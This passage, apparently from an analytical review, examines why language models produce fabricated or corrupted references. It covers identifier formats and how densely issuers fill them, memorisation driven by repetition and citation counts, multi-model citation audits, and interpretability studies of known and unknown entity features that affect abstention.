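arXiv also registers a DOI for every paper, made up of 10.48550/arXiv. and the paper's arXiv number. A model that has learned this rule and recalls the number needs no further information. If it has guessed the number, the DOI will be wrong in the same way. The two identifiers will then agree, but the agreement is no evidence for either, because they contain a single guess written twice.

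The ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), works similarly. As *Anthology Identifiers* (2022) explains, each recent paper has an ID made up of the year, venue, volume and paper number, and its web address is the site's domain followed by the ID. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), for instance, has the ID 2026.acl-long.914. Anyone who knows that it was a long paper at the ACL's 2026 conference can supply everything except 914. If the numbering has no gaps, the volume contains at least 914 papers, so at least 9.8 bits of information are missing.

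ACL has based its DOIs on these IDs since 2014, but a model that has learned the rule can still make mistakes. According to the Anthology's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the prefix changed from 10.3115 to 10.18653 in 2015. DOIs assigned under the new prefix through September 2026 also contain "v1/", which suggests that later ones have another form. If so, a model trained before that change would get the newer DOIs wrong by applying the old rule correctly. Volume names can also cause errors. *Anthology Identifiers* gives 2020.acl-1.12 as an example of an ID, but then uses the equally plausible 2020.acl-main.12 in the paper's address.

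### Dense and sparse ranges

The bits tell us how unlikely a correct guess is. What a wrong guess opens depends on how densely the issuer has filled the range. Suppose that M strings look equally plausible to a model, and that N of them, including the right one, belong to real works. One guess then has three possible results:

- P(right work) = 1/M
- P(another real work) = (N − 1)/M
- P(nothing) = (M − N)/M

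A wrong guess almost always opens an unrelated work when the density, N/M, is close to 1, and almost always opens nothing when the density is close to 0.

If a model picked a five-digit serial number at random for an arXiv identifier from September 2026, it would choose among 99,999 numbers, of which about 40,363 belong to papers. The identifier would lead to an unrelated paper about 40% of the time and to nothing otherwise. If the model had learned that the numbers stop at around 40,000, nearly every guess would lead to a paper, because arXiv rarely removes one. As of 12 March 2026, arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page listed 2,980,812 submissions and only 156 deleted articles.

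The format alone can change how often a guessed identifier matches a real paper. In October 2014, arXiv received 8,871 papers and used four-digit serial numbers, so a random four-digit number for that month would have matched a paper 89% of the time. Three months later, arXiv switched to five digits. In September 2016, it received slightly more papers, but a random five-digit number would have matched one only about 10% of the time.

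How often a guessed DOI matches a real one depends on how the publisher assigns suffixes. If a publisher numbers articles in order of acceptance, most numbers in the range are used, but if it numbers manuscripts on arrival, every rejected manuscript can leave a gap. Suffixes based on page numbers leave more gaps. An issue with 150 pages and 15 articles has only 15 first pages, so nine in ten page numbers would lead nowhere. Random suffixes are the hardest to guess. Eight letters and digits allow about 2.8 trillion combinations, so if a publisher had used 100,000 of them, only one guess in 28 million would match a real DOI. Crossref recommends random suffixes for other reasons, but they would also make invented DOIs much easier to detect.

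A wrong identifier is worse for readers when it comes from a dense range, because the link works. The earlier example of a real title with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper is the kind of error to expect from such a range. A program that checks only whether the number exists would accept it. To catch the error, the program has to compare the title in the reference with the title of the record.

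### Where GPT-4o's invented DOIs led

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, checked where invented DOIs led. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write six literature reviews, each in a new session. They requested a general overview and a review of digital treatments for each of major depressive disorder, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance). Each prompt asked for about 2,000 words and at least 20 citations.

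GPT-4o produced 176 citations, of which 35 (19.9%) were fabricated. The researchers counted a citation as real if its title and authors closely matched an actual publication, even if the DOI was wrong. They searched for each one in Google Scholar and, if necessary, other databases, then checked the relevant journal issue before calling a work fabricated.

The rate varied widely by disorder, from 6% for depression (4 of 68) to 28% for binge eating (17 of 60) and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48). The narrower prompt had no consistent effect. For binge eating, the rate rose from 17% in the general review to 46% in the specialised one, but for body dysmorphic disorder it fell from 32% to 24%. There was only one review for each prompt, so some of these differences may come from a single run of good or bad citations.

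Of the fabricated citations, 33 had a DOI. Twelve of these DOIs were invalid or did not work, and 21 (64%) opened unrelated journal articles. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for that percentage is about 47% to 78% even if we treat the 33 DOIs as independent. They may not be independent, because they came from only six reviews.

Still, 64% is far too high for random strings. GPT-4o must either have built DOIs that followed publishers' patterns closely enough to fall in ranges where many numbers are assigned, or have reproduced real DOIs from its training data and attached them to the wrong references. Either would produce working links to the wrong articles, and Linardon and colleagues did not try to determine which happened. One could test this by changing the last digits of each DOI and checking how many of the neighbouring DOIs exist. If GPT-4o built the DOIs from patterns,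 the share that work should be close to the share of neighbours that exist. If it reproduced real ones, they should work even where most of their neighbours do not, and tend to open widely cited articles.

The 141 real citations fit the idea that a DOI often needs more memorised detail than other fields. The DOI was wrong in 51 of the 135 that had one (38%), more often than any other field, while the author list was wrong in 15%. The share of wrong DOIs was 27% for depression, 34% for binge eating and 65% for body dysmorphic disorder. (The paper's discussion says that 77 of the real citations contained errors, but its table shows that 77 were fully accurate and 64 had errors.) However, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* that nine open models got author names wrong more often than DOIs.

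### Web addresses

A web address begins with a domain, which a model can easily learn for any well-known site. A section name or a date may follow, and often a few words from the title joined by hyphens. For example, four pages discuss the limit arXiv set in October 2026 on how many papers an author could submit: Boboris's announcement, the Times Higher Education article, Gault's (2026) article for the news site 404 Media, and Lemire's (2026) blog post *Research paper overload*. All four addresses contain readable words, but the sites chose the words differently.

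| Page | Headline | Words in the address |
|---|---|---|
| Gault | arXiv Is Rate Limiting Submissions Because It Can't Keep up With AI Slop | The whole headline, without the apostrophe |
| Times Higher Education | Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap | submissions-preprint-server-keep-rising-despite-author-cap |
| Lemire | Research paper overload: submissions capped at two a month | arxiv-capped-submissions-at-two-a-month |
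| Boboris | Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI: arXiv's Updated Rate Limit Policy | updated-rate-limit-policy |

A model that had learned Gault's headline and how the site forms its addresses could produce the address exactly. For the Times Higher Education page, it would also have to leave out "to". That page's code contains a second title, with "arXiv" in place of "preprint server", so a model that had learned a genuine title might still produce the wrong words. Lemire's address contains "arxiv", which is not in his headline, and Boboris's contains only the last four words of hers. Both of these addresses also include the publication date, so a model would need the exact day.

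Any of these variations would look natural to a reader, so it is easy to compose a plausible address. Getting the address exactly right is much harder, because one wrong word usually breaks the link. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of the eight words in the Times Higher Education address right, independently of the others, it will get all eight right only 43% of the time. One wrong word in a title matters less, since a search engine will probably still find the article.

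Readable addresses are also very sparse. A site uses only one or two of the many phrases that would suit a news story, so a wrong guess normally leads to an error page, though some sites redirect near misses to the right page. Invented package names normally fail too, at least until somebody registers them. However, a dead link does not prove that a model invented the address, because the model may have correctly recalled the address of a page that has since moved or disappeared.

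## How repetition turns guesses into recall

Whether a model memorises the parts of a reference that follow no rule depends heavily on how often they appear in its training data.

### Verbatim text and correct answers

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested how repetition affects verbatim memory. They used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, because its training text is public. They gave a model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage from that text, and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced those 50 tokens exactly. Fifty tokens is about 25 words, roughly the length of a short reference.

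The models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times, and did much better on passages that appeared hundreds of times. The trend was log-linear, so each doubling of the copies added about the same number of percentage points to the share reproduced. Larger models also memorised more, gaining 19 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Longer prompts helped too, with the largest model completing 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450. A model may therefore fail to produce a reference when someone asks for papers on a topic, but complete it when given the authors and title.

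An exact match does not prove recall, because some text is predictable. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2, an older model trained on a different collection, on passages from GPT-Neo's training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences and stock phrases, so it probably composed most of them rather than recalling them.

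*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth et al., 2024) divides memorised text in a similar way. A model recites text that appears many times in its training data, reconstructs text that follows a predictable pattern, and recollects text that is neither common nor predictable. It can do more than one of these in a single reference, for example by reciting a famous title and reconstructing the DOI from the volume and article number.

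A model can also know a fact without reproducing any particular passage. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared how often models answered questions correctly with the number of relevant training documents. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with 10 relevant documents to over 55% on those with 10,000. When fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, the number that mentioned only one of them did not predict accuracy. If references work the same way, a famous author's name does little to help a model recall that author's obscure papers.

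People did best on the questions about rare facts, so models probably don't fail on them just because they are harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, but a smaller corpus alone would not explain why the loss was concentrated in questions with many relevant documents. In a more recent review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that failures on rare knowledge persist even though larger models do better on average.

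### Citation counts as a measure of exposure

Outsiders cannot count how often a reference appears in a commercial model's training data, so Niimi used citation counts as a stand-in, since a highly cited paper appears in more bibliographies, blog posts and course materials. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five "recent academic papers" on each of 20 computer-science topics and told it to leave a field blank if unsure. Of the 100 records, 15 were correct, 68 matched a real paper but had at least one detail wrong, and 17 matched no real paper.

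For the real papers, Niimi turned the generated record and the true one into vectors and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The measure is forgiving. A record with invented co-authors, journal, volume and pages still scored 0.80. The fitted line was

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

with a correlation of 0.75, so a tenfold increase in citations added about 0.20. (The fit used 81 records, although the scores imply that 83 were real.)

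Niimi also scored each record 2 if correct, 1 if partly wrong and 0 if fabricated, and compared papers above and below the median of 818 citations. The average was 1.245 above the median and 0.725 below it. This comparison is partly circular, because a fabricated paper has no citations and so always falls in the lower group. The averages imply that the upper group had 49 records and the lower group 51. If all 17 fabrications were in the lower group, the real papers there averaged 1.09, and most of the difference disappears. The fitted line avoids this problem because it leaves out the fabrications.

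The study is best known for two thresholds. The first, about 90 citations, is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve. Niimi interprets it as the point where GPT-4.1 begins to shift from composing records to recalling them. But Niimi first rescaled the similarities so that the worst record scored 0 and the best scored 1. The midpoint therefore depends on how bad the worst record in this small sample was.

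Niimi says near-verbatim recall begins at the second threshold, about 1,250 citations. This threshold comes from a single record, a paper on deep learning for tabular data that had 1,248 citations, the fewest in the near-perfect group. Errors still occur above that number, and Niimi's own examples are papers with 2,613 to 19,612 citations. The fitted curve has covered only 80% of its range at 1,248 citations and doesn't reach 90% until about 6,000. By the same arithmetic as before, only 12 of the 49 papers with more than 818 citations came out fully correct.

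### Which fields become reliable first

Niimi checked seven fields separately in the 68 partly wrong records. Titles and first authors became more accurate starting at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations and then improved. Volumes and pages stayed unreliable even for highly cited papers. Niimi attributes this to people mentioning titles and first authors in many kinds of text, but rarely giving volumes and pages outside reference lists.

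Unlike the other details, the year's accuracy had almost no correlation with citations (0.04, compared with 0.60 for titles). Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 usually picks a year when research on the topic was active, rather than recalling the year of a particular paper.

A possible simpler explanation is the prompt, which specified recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023 to show the format. All four of Niimi's examples of incorrect references to highly cited papers are dated 2023, while the real papers appeared between 2020 and 2022. A wrong year can also lead to a second error. GPT-4.1 placed a 2020 article from *Communications of the ACM* in volume 66 instead of 63. Volume 66 would be expected for 2023 if the journal publishes one volume a year. GPT-4.1 also gave a paper supposedly from NeurIPS 2023 the volume number 36, which fits the sequence of 33 for 2020 and 34 for 2021.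 It apparently generated the volume numbers to match the year.

The field analysis leaves out the 15 fully correct records, all of which had the right year and 12 of which were above the median in citations. It therefore excludes some of the cases in which a high citation count and a correct year go together.

Studies of other models also suggest that years can be learned. Chen and colleagues found that open models gave years about as accurately as titles. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models a paper's title and first author and asked for the full entry. The models gave the right year for 98.7% of highly cited papers and 88.3% of little-cited ones. However, these models could search the web, and search may also work better for well-known papers.

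In a follow-up, *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) kept 2023 as the sample year but asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for "famous" journal articles. Between 49% and 66% of the records were fully correct, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before answering. The models were newer and the request was different, so comparing these results with GPT-4.1's 15% cannot isolate the effect of one word. The results do show that most records can be correct even with a sample year of 2023. Settling the question for GPT-4.1 would require rerunning the original prompt without "recent" and with several sample years.

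The follow-up also found that a model may change details it has probably memorised. The prompt allowed only journal articles, but much of the best-known work on these topics appeared at conferences. Without reasoning, both models mostly cited conference papers anyway. With reasoning, they followed the restriction more often, partly by presenting conference papers as journal articles. The share of such records rose from 2.8% to 9.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 4.4% to 10.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. For example, Autoformer, a widely cited NeurIPS paper on forecasting, appeared as an article in an IEEE journal with an invented volume and page numbers. Niimi infers from the paper's citation count that the model had memorised the true venue, but did not ask the model for it directly.

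### When similar papers merge

The most cited of GPT-4.1's errors combines two real papers by the same lead author. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" at a conference in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. GPT-4.1 listed most of the authors correctly but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" and the source as *Communications of the ACM*, 2023. The first half of that title matches the 2014 paper, and the journal matches the 2020 one. Niimi attributes the second half to the wording of survey papers, but it may come from "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives", a 2013 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent. Bengio and Courville also co-wrote both Goodfellow papers.

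Niimi scored this record as a real paper with errors, matching it to the 2020 article. It could equally count as a composite.

To explain the merger, Niimi compares the model to a Hopfield network, a simple mathematical model of memory. Such a network stores patterns as stable states and, when given part of a pattern, settles into the nearest one. If two stored patterns are very similar, it can settle into a blend that matches neither. In the modern version, the network retrieves a weighted average of its patterns. With two patterns, the weight of the first is

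w₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

where s₁ and s₂ measure how well each pattern fits the cue. If the scores are 5 and 1, the first pattern gets 98% of the weight, and the network retrieves it almost unchanged. If they are 5 and 4.9, the split is 52 to 48 and the result is a mixture. A cue such as "Goodfellow, generative adversarial" would fit both papers about equally well.

Niimi cites Ramsauer and colleagues, who showed that transformer attention can be written in this form. But attention compares tokens in the text the model is currently processing, whereas references from training are stored in the weights. Niimi calls the explanation "a conceptual analogy rather than a direct mechanistic proof", which seems right. Next-token prediction can also explain the merger without any stable states. After "Generative Adversarial", both "Nets" and "Networks" are likely continuations, and a model that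 produces "Nets" can still go on to produce the journal that goes with "Networks".

### Larger models recall less-cited papers

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested the link between exposure and recall on 38 models. They asked each one for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the bibliographic database OpenAlex, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Each reference received a score between 0 and 1 for how well its details matched a real work, multiplied by a score for relevance. For 16 open models of known size, the best fit was

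score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the middle of the curve, a model with ten times as many parameters would score about 0.68 instead of 0.32, while a topic with ten times as many works would raise the score only from about 0.44 to 0.56. The formula explains 60% of the variation.

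The number of works on a topic is a rougher measure of exposure than a paper's citation count, and it also affects how easy the task is. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, but only 32 works exist on rural school dropout, which makes finding ten relevant ones much harder.

Larger models tend to recall references to less-cited papers. Among each model's correct references, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 50 times as many parameters. The trend held across ten models from four families. Niimi's thresholds are therefore best read as estimates for GPT-4.1, and a larger model would probably reach the same accuracy at lower citation counts.

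The weakest models have very little to recall, so they repeat the same titles or names. Eight of the nine political-science references from Llama 3.2 1B cited the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years. The prompt contained no sample year, so this is some independent evidence that a model can learn a title well before it learns the date. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic.

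Smith and colleagues also explain these results by interference, but of a more general kind than Niimi's. A model stores far more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, so the vectors for different concepts overlap, and retrieving one picks up a little of many others. Repetition strengthens the signal for a concept, and a larger model has less overlap and so less noise. The model recalls the concept if the signal exceeds the noise. This accounts for the joint effect of size and repetition, but background noise from thousands of concepts would not by itself make a model merge two papers by Goodfellow. Smith and colleagues say that their data are consistent with this account but do not rule out others.

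Matthew Smith, one of the paper's five authors, co-founded SourceVerify, the service that checked the references. The other four ran the comparison with human reviewers. SourceVerify missed 17 real works in 301 ratings but never accepted a reference that the reviewers considered fake.

### An audit of ten models

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, by M. Z. Naser, covers ten commercially available models, mostly small or mid-sized, without web search. The 101 topics came from structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine, and language technology and AI. For each topic, a "seminal" prompt asked for the most important and influential papers, and a "recent" prompt asked for significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Every model answered each prompt three times.

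Naser's software looked for each reference in three databases and scored the best match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. It classed everything below 80 as hallucinated. The last column of the table shows the results with a cut-off of 65.

| Model | References | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
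| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The cut-off matters so much because 58.3% of the "hallucinated" references scored between 65 and 79, a group that Naser labels "probable real". GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for 75 of these and found that 71 referred to real works. Even a correct reference can end up in this group if it omits a subtitle. If a title has ten distinct words and the reference leaves out a four-word subtitle, it gets 36 of the 60 points for the title and at most 76 in total. Most references in this group are therefore corrupted references to real works, or correct ones that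 the software failed to match. If we count the whole group as real, the overall hallucination rate falls from 41.7% to 17.4%, and Kimi K2.5 drops from sixth place to last.

Another 31% of the unmatched references scored 50 to 64, which Naser describes as damaged versions of real titles. Only 6.0% scored below 30 and resembled nothing in the databases. For most of these models, outright invention was therefore much rarer than the headline rates suggest. The two GPT-5 models made errors that were further from any real title. About a third of their unmatched references scored 30 to 49, compared with 1% to 3% for nearly every other model.

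Using the stricter cut-off, the models hallucinated 74.1% of references when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% when it asked for seminal work. All ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. We would expect this if repetition drives recall, because recent papers have had less time to accumulate mentions and some may have appeared after training ended. Niimi's request for recent papers probably made GPT-4.1 look worse for the same reason.

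These two rates are strangely high, though. The rate for recent work is higher than every model's overall rate, and the rate for seminal work is higher than all but Claude Haiku 4.5's. If the audit contained only these two kinds of request, the overall rate would be between 55.0% and 74.1%, but it is 41.7%.

The likely explanation is a third task, described in the appendix, in which models had to choose five papers from a list of candidates. The number of responses implies that each model answered 606 prompts from memory and 606 with a list. If each answer from memory contained eight references, the minimum that the prompt requested, a model would give 4,848 references from memory and 3,030 from lists, or 7,878 in all. Three of the ten models came within 150 of that total. If about 65% of the references from memory and none of those from lists were unmatched, the overall unmatched rate would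 be about 40%.

This split can only be approximate, because GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 had more unmatched references than it allows. Even so, the overall rates probably understate how often these models failed when working from memory. The understatement may be greatest for GPT-5-mini, which gave only 3,555 references. If it chose five papers from every list, it copied 3,030 of those references, and its low rate of 11.4% is weak evidence about its memory.

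When Naser's prompts told the models not to cite any papers, authors or references, the models gave no formal citations. Naser treats these prompts as simply not requesting citations, and also concludes that fabrication is "induced, not intrinsic". The result shows that the models followed the instruction, but not whether they would cite anything if a prompt did not mention citations.

### Checking references by repetition

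If a model recalls real references and composes false ones, it should repeat the real ones more consistently when asked the same question again. Naser found that 28.6% of the titles a model gave in only one of three attempts matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. Agreement between models was a stronger sign that a work existed. Among titles given by a single model, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 95.6% of those given by three or more.

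The candidate lists may have inflated these figures, since models that choose from the same list will often pick the same real papers. But Xu and colleagues also found that valid references recurred across repeated runs more than invented ones did.

In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked the model, without access to search, for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, once with low and once with high reasoning effort. Between July and September 2026, software verified 78.3% of the references at low effort and 84.8% at high effort. The weights were the same in both cases, so recall evidently depends on how a model uses its memory as well as on what it has stored. Mobini and colleagues caution that the extra effort may simply have led GPT-5.5 to choose better-known or better-indexed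 works.

About 7,300 of the 20,000 low-effort references also appeared in the high-effort lists. Going by the published totals, roughly 89% of these were verified, compared with 72% of those that did not reappear. Repetition was still informative, but the gap was much smaller than in Naser's audit. Keeping only the repeated references would have discarded 58% of the verified ones, probably affecting less famous works most. Repetition also cannot catch an error that a model has learned from a widely copied faulty reference, because the model will reproduce the error just as consistently.

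Naser's text-only classifier does not require repeated questions. One of the 27 properties it uses is whether a reference contains "et al.", which appeared in 5% of invented references and 22% of verified ones. On references from models absent from its training data, its AUC ranged from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

These scores are hard to interpret because the classifier learned from the stricter labels, and most references they label "hallucinated" are probably real works. Shortened author lists could also lower the match score that determined the label. If the references copied from lists had fuller details than those written from memory, the classifier may partly have learned to distinguish the two tasks.

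## How recognising a name can trigger an answer

Repetition affects which details a model can recall, but a model that cannot recall a detail could still abstain. One reason it may answer anyway is grading that rewards guesses. Another, suggested by studies of models' internal activity, is that a familiar name in the question weakens some models' tendency to abstain. An author's name can be very familiar to a model that has learned little about the author's papers.

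### How a model retrieves a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Here Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and Apple is the missing attribute. For each model, the researchers used about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly.

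In every layer of a transformer, a token's hidden state h changes by the addition of two vectors:

new h = h + a + m

The vector a comes from attention, and m comes from a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. Anything the model has stored about Beats Music must therefore pass through attention to reach the last token, "by", where the model predicts the next token.

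Retrieval begins at the last token of the subject's name, where feed-forward networks in the early layers add associations to the hidden state. Geva and colleagues found the highest-scoring tokens for these hidden states. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject, judging by Wikipedia passages about it. In GPT-2, this share fell by about 88% when the researchers switched off the early feed-forward updates, but by less than 30% when they switched off attention.

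Next, attention carries the relation to the last token of the sentence. Finally, in the upper layers, attention heads (units of attention that work in parallel within a layer) use the relation to extract the right attribute from the enriched subject. The researchers established this order by stopping the last token from attending to other words. The probability of the right answer fell by 35% to 45% when the last token couldn't attend to the relation, and by up to 60% when it couldn't attend to the subject. Blocking attention to the subject had the most effect in later layers.

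The last step selects one association from many. In 68% of GPT-2's sentences, the answer ranked first in the attention update of at least one layer, but it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state.

These experiments cover only correct answers, so they don't show what happens when the enriched subject lacks the attribute, for example because the model has learned an author's field and employer but not the titles of the author's papers.

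### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked at the last token of a name for signs of whether the model could recall facts about its bearer. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The directions d₁, d₂, … and the vector b are the same for every token. Training keeps nearly all the amounts a₁, a₂, … at zero for any one token, so each hidden state can be described by a short list of active directions. Researchers treat many of these directions as features.

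The researchers collected the names of about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They looked for features that were active on one group but not the other, and chose those that separated the two groups best in their weakest category. In Gemma 2 2B, the features that separated the groups best were in the middle layers.

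The chosen "known" feature responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, while the "unknown" feature responded to "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Neither feature is a perfect detector. On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown feature was active for 53% and the known feature for 6% in Gemma 2 2B. The figures were 55% and 22% in Gemma 2 9B, and 76% and 13% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

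To see whether the features affect abstention, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names, and it abstained on some of them. When they steered it with the unknown feature, it abstained on nearly all of them and also declined to answer a question about a famous player. Removing the unknown feature's direction from the model's weights made abstention much rarer. Steering with the known feature reduced abstention only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer to a question it otherwise declined, such as one about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and in Llama the known feature did not reduce abstention at all.

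The features came from the base model, which had not been trained to abstain, yet they changed whether the chat model abstained. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training reused an existing mechanism.

They also found that two attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 18 and 20, attended more to known names than to unknown ones. These heads extract attributes, such as "Clippers" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. Steering with the unknown feature reduced their attention even to known names, and steering with the known feature increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model both more likely to abstain and less able to retrieve whatever it has stored.

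This effect on attention is not equally solid in every model. Ferrando and colleagues compared the best unknown feature with ten random ones. It lowered attention to the name by significantly more in nine comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and in all ten for Llama, but in only one for Gemma 2 9B. (That model's second-best unknown feature did so in nine.)

### Default abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They drew attribution graphs, which show the features that contributed to a particular output word and the earlier features that activated them. They then tested the graphs by strengthening or suppressing features.

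One example used an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", the kind of well-formed guess that pretraining teaches. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

In the chat, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group that the researchers call "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly towards the apology. Features that respond to chat prompts in general activated this group, which suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the push towards the apology, and they too seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

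Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to Jordan. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. When that group is weak or inactive, the model answers "Basketball".

### A paper by Andrej Karpathy

The researchers then asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and very famous 2012 paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. The answer is therefore a corrupted reference rather than a fabricated one.

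When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper by him. The "can't answer" features and two features for unknown names were active, and none of the "known answer" features were. For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The researchers suggest that recognising Karpathy's name suppressed the model's abstention, so it then had to produce a title whether or not it had one.

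They changed the features in both directions:

| Question | Normal reply | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Abstains | Strengthen "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Strengthen "unknown name" features | Does not abstain |
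| A paper by Batson | Abstains | Strengthen "known answer" features | Hallucinates |
| A paper by Karpathy | Names another team's paper | Suppress "known answer" features | Abstains once the suppression is strong enough |

The last two rows are the best evidence that familiarity with an author can trigger an answer even without knowledge of the author's papers. The same features can make the model invent a paper for Batson and decline to name one for Karpathy.

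The researchers treat the model's choice of title as a reasonable guess, since Karpathy is known for deep learning and the paper is a landmark of that field. But Karpathy was also first author on a 2014 paper, "Large-scale Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks". The model may have partly recalled that title and confused it with a more famous one that has nearly the same wording, much as GPT-4.1 merged two papers by Goodfellow. In that case the "known answer" features were not entirely wrong, because the model did have some information about his papers. Asking it who wrote the 2014 paper would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

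### Do models ordinarily use these features?

Anthropic's researchers note that their interventions had to be quite strong, compared with how active the features were on the original prompts, to have interesting effects. Strengthening the "unknown name" features also unexpectedly failed to make the model abstain about Jordan. They conclude that the features they identified are only part of the mechanism. The account of abstention also rests on four chat prompts, so we can't tell how often a familiar name leads to a wrong answer.

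Strong interventions are a problem because they can push a model into states that ordinary text never produces. The vector that Ferrando and colleagues added was about twice as long as the hidden state, and their examples show that the results can be erratic. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player their test classed as unknown to the model. At a steering strength of 200, it replied that it lacked access to such information, and at 500 it called him a professional soccer player.

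Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same features at more natural strengths. They first reproduced the published effect on 400 questions about unknown names, where strong steering raised Gemma 2 2B's abstention rate from 33% to 79%. They then changed the unknown feature at just the last token of the name, on 400 new questions. Setting it to a high value that still occurs on ordinary prompts raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to a value above any they saw on ordinary prompts raised abstention by 12 points.

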